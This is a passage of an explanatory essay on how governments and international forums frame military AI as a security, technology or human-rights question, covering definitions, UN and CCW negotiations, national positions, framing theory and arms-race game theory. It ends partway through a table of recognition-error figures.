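# Security, technology or human rights: how states and commissions frame military AI

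## Military AI, the forums that govern it, and what a frame is

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. Most of it is used, or planned, for tasks other than attacking, such as managing supplies, sorting satellite images, detecting intruders in military networks and training recruits in simulated battles. A smaller part helps decide what to attack or carries out the attack. Governments have discussed these uses at the United Nations since 2014, and since about 2023 they have paid growing attention to the others. They disagree about the rules and about what kind of problem military AI is. The same armed drone can be seen as a response to a rival's drones, as a machine with an error rate, or as a way of killing people without anyone having judged that they should die.

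### Weapons that choose targets and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without intervention by its operator. The term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. An ordinary armed drone does not qualify, because a remote pilot steers it and decides when to fire. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, write that an autonomous weapon differs in using data from its own sensors to navigate and, potentially, to target.

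Such weapons already exist. Israel has built the Harpy, a "loitering munition", since the 1990s. Its operator launches it towards an area, where it circles until it picks up a radar signal that matches one in its memory, then dives into the source. Nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. Matching a signal against a stored list needs no machine learning, so a weapon can be autonomous without AI, as Unal and Richard (2024) point out in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office. AI gives a weapon more freedom in how it reaches its goal, which they argue makes its actions harder to predict.

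The wording of the definition affects which weapons the talks cover. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings whose definition Bode and Huelss adopt, wrote that the weapons "select and engage" targets. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to add "identify" as a further condition because they feared the talks would otherwise cover guided missiles, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Most other states replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could make the definition too narrow. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a defining text in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), so older statements that no agreed definition exists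 are out of date.

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one screen and marks objects that may be targets. Staff check the marked objects, and someone else decides whether to attack.

That boundary is less firm than it sounds. Unal and Richard treat military decisions as a continuum, from "upstream" tasks, such as analysing images or estimating damage to civilians, to the "downstream" tasks of selecting and engaging a target. Image analysis that warns of approaching troops can also generate a list of targets to bomb. They also cite "automation bias", the tendency of people to accept what a machine proposes. An officer with a few seconds for each recommendation formally makes the decision but may exercise little judgment.

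A common shorthand describes where the person stands in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has chosen or approved that target.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on US warships works this way when its crew sets it to shoot down incoming missiles automatically.
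- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody supervises the attack after activation. The Harpy belongs here.

The weakness of this scheme is that it doesn't account for how much time operators have to act. Unal and Richard point out that a system acting at machine speed leaves them little or no room to observe, interfere or break off. A person on the loop who has half a second to react is in practice out of the loop. This is one reason much of the debate has moved to "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and authority over each use of force to be responsible for it.

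### The law of war and the law of human rights

Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits how and against whom armies may use force. Three of its rules recur in discussions of military AI. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target, choosing a less harmful method where possible, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

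None of these rules forbids killing as such. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep.

Human rights law protects individuals against states, and outside the conduct of hostilities it allows lethal force only as a last resort, to protect life. A police officer who finds a dangerous suspect asleep has to arrest him. The treaty basis for this rule is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits the arbitrary taking of life. Human rights law still applies during war, but the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that humanitarian law determines which killings in the conduct of hostilities count as arbitrary. The last-resort rule therefore matters most away from the battlefield, in policing and at borders. Unal and Richard expect some military technology to be used there, such as military-grade facial recognition.

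Both bodies of law apply to people and states. A machine can't be guilty, and Unal and Richard conclude that a human has to make the legal assessment of an attack. States took a similar position in Geneva in 2019, when they agreed that humans must remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

### Where states decide, and by what rule

The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which meets in Geneva. The convention sets out general terms, and its protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions, each covering a type of weapon. States adopted the convention in 1980 and its most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Since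 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts has led the work on autonomous weapons. Despite its name, the group is made up of state delegations, and it also decides by consensus. Its task for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

Critics call the consensus rule a de facto veto that leads to weak results or none. The argument for the rule is that it keeps the states that build these weapons in the negotiations, and that a protocol they accepted would cover the arsenals that matter most.

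The UN General Assembly includes all UN members and can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on drafts in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes on them afterwards. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and one on military AI in general by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Three weeks later the CCW's conference, which decides by consensus, gave the expert group two more years and left the legal form of the result open, as reported in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

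The Assembly can act faster, but its resolutions on disarmament carry less force because they are recommendations. It can, however, open its own treaty negotiations. Bruun and colleagues add that states could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

The Human Rights Council, also in Geneva, has 47 member states and decides by majority. It appoints independent experts who report on particular abuses. One of these experts, Heyns, raised autonomous weapons there in 2013, a year before the CCW took them up. The Council can examine the conduct of police as well as armies, but it does not negotiate arms treaties.

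The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of voluntary summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy the same year. Governments choose whether to endorse the texts these initiatives produce, so opponents cannot block them but do not have to change anything either. In submissions to a report by the UN secretary-general, some respondents called the initiatives useful but warned that they could fragment the field and undermine more inclusive talks.

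### What a forum or a government can produce

A treaty protocol is the strongest measure available, but it binds only the states that join it. Many states want a two-tier protocol that would prohibit autonomous weapons nobody could use without violating humanitarian law and restrict all others. A political declaration contains promises without legal force, which governments can adopt quickly and abandon without breaking any law.

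A national directive is an order to a country's own forces. The best-known example is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012. A directive can affect daily practice more than a declaration because officers have to obey it, but the government that issued it can change it.

The fourth measure is the weapon review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Each state sets its own criteria and reviews its own weapons. Unal and Richard see two difficulties with AI. A system that keeps learning may behave differently after the review, so one check before purchase isn't enough. Reviewers also have to ask different questions about software that aims a weapon than about software that advises the person aiming it. Unal and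 Richard add that Article 36 may not cover every military use of AI, so it is unclear whether it applies to some decision-support systems.

The content of a rule and its legal form are separate choices. In 2023 the expert group agreed by consensus that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. A government could write the same limits into a protocol, a declaration or a directive, and much of the diplomatic dispute is about which of these to use.

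### Frames and their four functions

The standard definition of framing in communication research comes from Entman (1993), in *Framing*. To frame an issue is to select certain parts of it and give them "salience", so that an audience notices and remembers them more easily than the rest. According to Entman, a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a particular text need not contain all four. In his example, American news coverage during the Cold War presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and US support for the other side as the remedy.

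What a frame omits matters as much as what it includes, and people can disagree fiercely while sharing the same frame. Entman observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq immediately or try sanctions first. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was not among the options, and critics who proposed anything other than the two accepted remedies had little chance of influencing policy.

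The best-known evidence that wording alone can change choices is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Given this description, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same options by the number of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it.

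This result is striking, but it describes people who answer a question without preparation. Diplomats have instructions, lawyers and years of practice at reading other people's wording, so it would be rash to assume that a phrase shifts their opinions by fifty points. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience.

### Securitisation

A more specific theory deals with the word "security". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional idea that security concerns survival, but shifted the focus from threats themselves to how an issue comes to count as a threat. They called this process securitisation.

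Securitisation works through a speech act, an utterance that performs an action by being spoken, as a promise does. In E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory*, a "securitising actor", usually a government, declares that something valued, the "referent object", faces a threat to its existence. The actor says that delay would be fatal and proposes a response beyond normal politics. An audience then has to agree. If it refuses, the attempt fails and remains only a "securitising move". The chapter's clearest example is France after the Paris attacks of November 2015, when President François Hollande declared the country at war, ordered border controls and a state of emergency, and obtained both.

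Securitisation of military AI would begin if a minister argued that a rival's lead in AI endangered the nation's survival, so that commanders could no longer wait for the usual legal review. It would succeed if parliament agreed. Describing military AI as a security matter is not enough, because armed forces deal with threats routinely, and a ministry that buys targeting software through the ordinary budget and legal review suspends no rules. In Entman's terms, securitisation is one kind of frame, with survival as the problem and an exceptional measure as the remedy.

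The theory does not determine whether the threat is real. Some scholars consider a single dramatic speech too simple a model and prefer to study long negotiations between several speakers and audiences. Their objection is reasonable for weapons programmes, where much of the persuasion happens in committees and classified discussions.

### From a description to a measure

Four steps connect the way people talk about military AI with the rules they propose. A description singles out a risk, the risk suggests a forum with the standing to deal with it, and the forum can produce only certain measures. For a drone that hunts vehicles on its own, the steps might be as follows.

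| Description | Risk singled out | Likely forum | Likely measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Falling behind a rival; unintended escalation | Defence ministries, alliances, talks between rival powers | Procurement, national directives, confidence-building |
| Technology to be made reliable | Malfunction, bias, unpredictable behaviour | Technical bodies, voluntary summits | Testing standards, weapon reviews, political declarations |
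| Human rights and the laws of war | Unlawful killing for which nobody answers | CCW, General Assembly, Human Rights Council | Prohibitions and restrictions in a treaty |

These are tendencies, and the links between the columns need evidence. There is some evidence for the link between risk and forum. In May 2025, 96 states took part in two days of General Assembly consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Bruun and colleagues report that many participants welcomed the chance to raise human rights outside armed conflict and the spread of these weapons to non-state groups, because the CCW's talks deal mainly with humanitarian law.

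A state's preference for a forum can also shape how it frames the problem. A government that wants no treaty has good reason to prefer a forum where it holds a veto, and then to describe the problem in terms that suit that forum. Bruun and colleagues suspect something similar in the dispute over definitions. They trace its "seemingly technical disagreements" to states' interests in how broad or narrow the expert group's work should be.

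States also mix their descriptions. The Assembly's resolution of December 2025 on autonomous weapons lists humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns together, so it is hard to tell from a government's vote for it which of them that government takes seriously. Different concerns can also lead to the same measure. Unal and Richard connect shorter decision times with both tension between states and harm to civilians, and they propose human control to address both.

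Speakers mix the humanitarian law and human rights frames most often, sometimes within one sentence. Someone who calls an autonomous weapon a threat to human rights may mean that it could mistake a farmer for a soldier in war, or that police could one day use it against a crowd. The CCW is a natural place to raise the first concern, but the second falls largely outside its discussions.

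## Military AI as a security question

Defence ministries usually begin the case for military AI with another country's programme. A rival, they argue, is building drones that find their own targets, or software that plans strikes faster than any human staff. If it succeeds, its forces will act first, and a country that waited may lose a war or have to give way to threats. On this view, falling behind is the most important risk, so the country should spend more, buy faster, keep the details secret, and accept no outside rule that the rival could ignore. The moral judgement in this frame is that a government owes protection to its own citizens and soldiers before anyone else.

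Some security officials worry more about an unintended war than about falling behind, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions from officials who mainly fear falling behind. The latter fear currently prevails in Washington.

### Washington's case for speed

A memorandum of 9 January 2026 by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. Military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future", he wrote, "and therefore speed wins". He told commanders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its makers and users intend.

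The memorandum's orders follow from that ranking of risks. Forces should receive the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The Open Arsenal project is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A classified annex covers further programmes.

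This comes close to securitisation, since Hegseth invokes wartime urgency to suspend ordinary procedure. But the board can set aside only the department's own rules, not acts of Congress, and the humanitarian law that binds the United States still applies.

President Trump extended the approach to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He justified this by writing that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The aim is "overmatch", a clear superiority over any opponent. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons and told it to review the directive every year. He also required systems to be reliable and controllable, and he kept commanders accountable for how their forces use them. The administration thus accepts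 rules on military AI but wants Washington to write and revise them.

The Pentagon has since sought far more money for autonomous warfare and announced a new command for it. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon unit set up in late 2025, began with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a type of command that directs forces from all the services, either in one region or for one kind of task.

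Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to name a commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command is to start operating by 1 October. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that a new command of this kind needs congressional authorisation. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

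In Geneva, American diplomats oppose a fixed standard of human control over weapons, partly on legal grounds. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani list their recurring arguments in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The diplomats say that humanitarian law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that people remain accountable for what their weapons do. They argue that a fixed standard could weaken American forces against adversaries not bound by one. They also say that no single standard fits every weapon. A gun that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city.

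That last point is sound, but it doesn't rule out a treaty, because a protocol could set different requirements for different weapons. The case against a treaty depends more on the argument about unconstrained adversaries, which would apply to almost any limit that the adversary had not also accepted.

### Russia, Israel and India

The Russian Federation told the UN secretary-general in a 2024 submission that it wants the CCW to handle autonomous weapons because the expert group there balances humanitarian concerns against "the legitimate defense interests of States" and decides by consensus. It sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It also explicitly rejects the competing frame, arguing that human rights and the dictates of public conscience cannot be a sufficient reason to prohibit a weapon.

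Russia accepts human control as a constraint, but it leaves the form of control to each state and counts reliability, testing and limits on target types as ways of exercising it. It objects to the phrase "meaningful human control", which in its view only politicises the discussion. A Russian diplomat spoke more openly at a UN debate in May 2023, saying that many delegations put human control first but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different" (quoted in Hiebert, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

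Russia's proposed definition would narrow the subject further. It would cover only fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that operate without any operator involvement. Russia could say that this excludes loitering munitions such as the Harpy, because they are arguably ordnance and someone has to launch them.

Israel's 2024 submission relies on legal argument and names no rival. It says that existing law is sufficient and that no rule of international law refers to "human control". In Israel's view, control may help a commander comply with the rules on distinction or proportionality, but it is not an end in itself. Israel adds that nobody can judge a weapon's legality without knowing where and how an army means to use it. This is a defensible description of current law, but it does not answer the states that want a new treaty, because their complaint is that the law lacks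 a rule on human control.

India stands between the two camps. In a statement on the expert group's mandate, India said that it favours legally binding arms control in principle, but that "much more work is required" before negotiations on autonomous weapons. Its May 2025 working paper, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. States would regulate everything else "in accordance with national policies and requirements", and safeguards such as automatic deactivation would be voluntary. India also gives unusual weight to terrorists and other armed groups, and wants any framework to address governments that help them.

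In the Indian paper, national discretion protects weapons already in use. One clause says any framework should exclude them if they have a human in or on the loop. Russia likewise wants no special restrictions on its "existing highly automated" systems, and in the same document it calls talks on rules of behaviour for autonomous weapons premature. Together, these positions leave little time in which a rule could apply, because it would come too early while a weapon is in development and too late once an army depends on it. Russia, the United States and Israel were still calling demands for a protocol premature in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026).

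### China's five criteria

China appears more open to a ban. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones, a structure that resembles the two-tier approach many other governments favour. The effect depends on the definition. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

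1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

The paper suggests a legal ban, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, but only for weapons with all five characteristics. Applying these criteria to some examples shows how few weapons the ban would cover.

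| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Attacks regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Yes | No, the crew supervises | No | No | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes, after launch | Possibly | No, it seeks matching radars | No |
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes, once laid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical drone that learns which vehicles to hunt but obeys a recall signal | Yes | Yes, until recalled | No | No | Yes |

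None of the four qualifies. Most states have renounced the anti-personnel mine by treaty because it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, but even the mine does not qualify, because it does not learn.

An army would probably not want a weapon that meets all of the Chinese paper's criteria for an unacceptable weapon. It would attack anything, including its owner's troops, in ways its owner had not foreseen and could not halt. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would add little to existing law and barely restrict China. The paper defines acceptable weapons as those that are always under human control and that people can suspend at any time. This leaves some weapons in neither category, such as a drone that nobody can recall but that attacks only tanks.

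China's paper could be read more generously as an opening position for negotiation, since it describes its list as "not limited to" the five characteristics and invites more specific criteria for autonomy and learning. But China had proposed the same five in 2018, as *China's position on autonomous weapons* records, and did not loosen them in the four years before this paper. It also warns that general prohibitions could undermine "the legitimate defense capabilities of countries", and leaves each state to decide on measures for acceptable weapons.

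China does not appear to be waiting to acquire military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of purchase requests that the Chinese army has issued since 2022. They found prototypes of AI that can steer unmanned combat vehicles and strike targets on land, at sea and in space, Hiebert reports.

### When the danger is the war nobody chose

The same concern for national survival can support restraint, because automated weapons could start a war even between states that have kept pace with each other. Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait, each with defences that fire automatically. Because of a faulty sensor, one ship's defences mistake a passing drone for an attack and shoot it down. The other side's software classifies the shot as the start of a larger strike and returns fire. By the time an admiral has understood the first mistake, several more have followed and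 the two countries are at war.

Several governments told the UN secretary-general, for *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), that they feared the speed of AI-supported operations or a technical failure could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation. Several also mentioned an arms race and the spread of AI capabilities to armed groups, a spread that no multilateral framework currently controls. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, adds that freely available AI models let terrorist groups and militias do more damage.

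Governments that want to prevent escalation need arms control, which limits what both sides have or do, and confidence-building, which helps each side understand the other's behaviour. A lead over the rival doesn't solve the problem. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed rules for encounters between their warships in 1972, at the height of their naval competition. A modern counterpart could require states to mark unmanned vessels, announce tests, or keep a line open for reporting malfunctions. India's working paper includes confidence-building measures and exchanges of technical risk assessments, but only voluntary ones. Armed groups don't sign treaties, so export controls and secure storage are more likely to affect them.

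Some people argue for restraint on grounds of military advantage. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, urges Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. ARI presents this as the least that would "preserve military effectiveness". Its argument rests on operational risk, since a weapon is less useful to a commander who cannot predict what it will do. Human rights campaigners would support much the same law for different reasons.

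### The prisoner's dilemma

Two governments may both understand the danger of escalation and still build military AI. Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* reports that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" at the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026. Of the 85 participating countries, 35 endorsed the summit's final text, but the United States and China did not.

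In a simple numerical example, countries A and B each decide whether to build a certain autonomous weapon. Each pair of numbers gives A's result first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by building. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both build and receive 2 each, although each would have received 3 if both had restrained.

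A promise doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it. An agreement needs some way of catching and punishing a cheat. Let *p* be the probability that the other side detects a secret programme, and *F* the penalty that follows, measured in the same units. Building in secret while the other side restrains is now worth 4 − *pF* on average. Restraint is worth 3. A therefore keeps the agreement only if

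3 ≥ 4 − *pF*, which means *pF* ≥ 1.

The chance of detection times the penalty must at least equal the gain from cheating. (If B cheats, A compares 1 with 2 − *pF*, which gives the same threshold.) With a detection rate of 50 percent, a penalty of 2 is enough. At 10 percent, the penalty has to be 10, more than three times the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the table.

Penalties that large are hard to arrange between great powers. The most likely penalty is that the other side finds out in time and builds the weapon too, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 4 to 2. With a penalty of 2, deterrence by retaliation works only if the other side detects at least half of all violations.

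Software makes such a rate hard to reach. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos from space. But a drone that waits for its pilot's approval can have the same wings, camera, processor and warhead as one that attacks on its own. The difference may be a setting that a technician can change in minutes after an inspection. Inspectors would have to read the code to be sure, and no army will readily show a rival code that reveals how to deceive its weapons. Even with access, inspectors cannot reliably predict from a machine-learned model's files how it will behave in combat. CSIS adds that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to software that coordinates many drones and may run on a server far from the front.

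Besides the technical obstacles, governments raise legal ones. Russia stresses that Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their weapon reviews or tell anyone about them. It would exchange experience of reviews only voluntarily, and would take national security and trade secrets into account.

Some detection is still possible. The Georgetown researchers learned much about Chinese programmes from purchase requests. Wreckage contains chips and sometimes software. A weapon that keeps attacking targets after heavy jamming has cut its radio link probably isn't under a pilot's control. Limits on what outsiders can see, such as where a weapon operates or what kinds of target it hits, would also be easier to check than a rule about who made the decision.

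Calling military AI a prisoner's dilemma also assumes that it would be tolerable for both sides to build. Someone who takes escalation seriously might value that outcome at 0 instead of 2. Then, if B builds, A gets 1 by restraining and 0 by building, so building is no longer always A's best choice. Game theorists call this "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other. It is still dangerous, because each side hopes the other will swerve, but it leaves more room for bargaining.

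### Defence exemptions in European AI law

The most far-reaching general laws on AI exclude military uses. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, exempts any system sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs it. The exemption covers only exclusive use, so if the police later use an army's image-recognition software to search a crowd, the Act applies to that use.

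The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. In January 2021, the European Parliament had stressed that member states should coordinate their policies on military AI at European level, as the Belfer Center group notes.

The Council of Europe, which oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Article 3(4) excludes national defence from its scope. Article 3(2) gives national security a more limited exemption. States need not apply the treaty to their national security activities, but those activities must still comply with human rights law.

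These exemptions come from an earlier form of the security frame, the assumption that defending a country is its government's business and nobody else's. The Council of Europe's statute has excluded national defence since 1949, in almost the same words as the current exemption, and the EU's division of powers is also older than the current competition over AI. Fear of a Chinese or Russian lead therefore does not fully explain the exemptions. Negotiators applied the existing exclusion to AI without having to argue for it again.

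European legislators leave weapons to international law. But in the CCW, where states could add to that law, opponents of a protocol argue that existing law is already sufficient.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China, though rivals, have found narrow agreement on military AI. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of the meeting. They also called for prudence in developing military AI generally.

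The table of payoffs helps explain why this was possible. A government gains little by letting software launch its nuclear missiles while its rival keeps a human in charge, and it could destroy itself through a false alarm. Neither leader gave up an advantage he wanted, so the promise did not need inspectors to make it credible. (A country that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might see some value in automatic retaliation, which is one reason the promise isn't entirely empty.)

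The Lima statement covers only the decision on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022 by promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, wording that also appears in the United Nations report. Under the Lima statement, a president with ten minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning of attack would still make the decision, but would base it mostly on the software's output.

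The statement created no treaty, inspections or permanent body, and its standing in Washington is less clear than it was. In October 2024, Biden's officials had issued guidance with a related prohibition, which barred national security agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. In NSPM-11, Trump rescinded both the Biden memorandum behind that guidance and the "associated guidance". The published text of his replacement memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a new governance policy and a classified annex, either of which could restore the prohibition.

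This does not mean that the United States has let AI make the decision. In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. But the executive's public, written commitment is weaker than in 2024, so a rival has less to cite.

### Does talk of an arms race help cause one?

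Critics of the race frame think it is partly self-fulfilling. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that race language could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict, even if the race was largely imaginary. When one government announces that it must win, officials elsewhere see a threat and ask for money. The first government then cites those requests as evidence in its next announcement.

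The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed about a thousand land-based missiles during the 1960s, and the Soviet Union built up its own force to match.

Defenders of the frame reply that rival programmes exist, whatever anyone calls them. In the CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande support this argument with evidence from Ukraine, where drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Russia keeps improving the V2U, which the paper describes as fully autonomous, and its designers learn from every engagement. Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because a country that deliberates while its opponent experiments falls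 further behind.

I would not dismiss that reply, nor should anyone who has followed the war.

The evidence on rivals' progress toward autonomous weapons is uneven. Bondar and Mande state that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", by which they mean a drone that can carry out a whole mission without a link to its operator. Later in the paper, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The second claim makes a budget request sound much more urgent because it implies that a rival already has the technology, rather than being close to it.

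The order of events doesn't settle the dispute either. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its programme for analysing drone video with AI, in April 2017. China published its national AI plan in July, and Vladimir Putin said a few months later that the leader in AI would rule the world. Programmes and rhetoric developed at the same time, so the dates don't establish which drove the other.

The V2U is a real programme and a good reason to fund defences against drones, as well as drones that survive jamming. It is a weaker reason to treat testing as a "blocker", since an unreliable weapon that arrives early may not help the soldiers who receive it.

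How much the talk matters also depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma it hardly matters, because each side builds regardless of what it expects the other to do. But suppose that building alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because the weapon is unreliable or alarms allies. Each government then prefers to do what its rival does. If it thinks its rival will build with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3 − 2*q* and building is worth 2.5 − 0.5*q*, so restraint is better as long as *q* is below one third. A speech that raises its estimate of *q* from 20 to 40 percent would be enough to make it start a programme.

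Governments can learn about drones like the V2U by looking at the battlefield, and speeches add little to that evidence. But a rival's speeches and strategy papers are a large part of the evidence they have about weapons that nobody has built yet.

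## Military AI as a technology question

Officials who treat military AI as a technology start with the ways it can go wrong. A drone trained on desert footage may fail to recognise tanks in snow. Software may also show what engineers call bias, making more mistakes with the vehicles or clothing of one region because its developers had fewer examples from there. And soldiers may misuse a system that works well by giving it a job nobody tested it for, such as using software built to identify radars to identify people.

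These failures have familiar remedies. Developers can test the drone in the conditions it will meet, widen the training data, and keep records that let investigators follow an error back to its source (traceability). Armies can train operators, have lawyers review a weapon before soldiers receive it, and write requirements into purchase contracts. In this frame, it is wrong to be careless, for example by fielding a badly tested system, but there is no moral objection to a machine choosing targets if it chooses them well.

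Governments that agree on little else can accept most of this, because every army wants its weapons to work and a duty to test them does not require giving any up.

### Does precision spare civilians?

The optimistic version of the technology frame presents military AI as good for civilians. President Trump wrote in a June 2026 memorandum, published by the White House, that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The mechanism is plausible. Better recognition software mistakes fewer buses for troop carriers, and a weapon that lands within a metre of its aim point can carry a smaller warhead. A drone can also wait and look again without risking a pilot.

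This argument concerns harm per attack, but total harm also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes and 10 of them kill civilians. If AI halves that rate to 5 percent but finds targets fast enough for 300 strikes, 15 strikes will kill civilians.

More accurate weapons don't prevent strikes on wrongly identified targets. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly hit a girls' school that its records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

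### A recogniser that is right 98 percent of the time

Claims about precision usually come with a percentage, and the percentage can mislead. Imagine software that looks for military vehicles in drone video. In tests it finds 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles. An army then uses it over a town where 1 vehicle in 100 is military. For 10,000 vehicles, the results would be:

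| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilian | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
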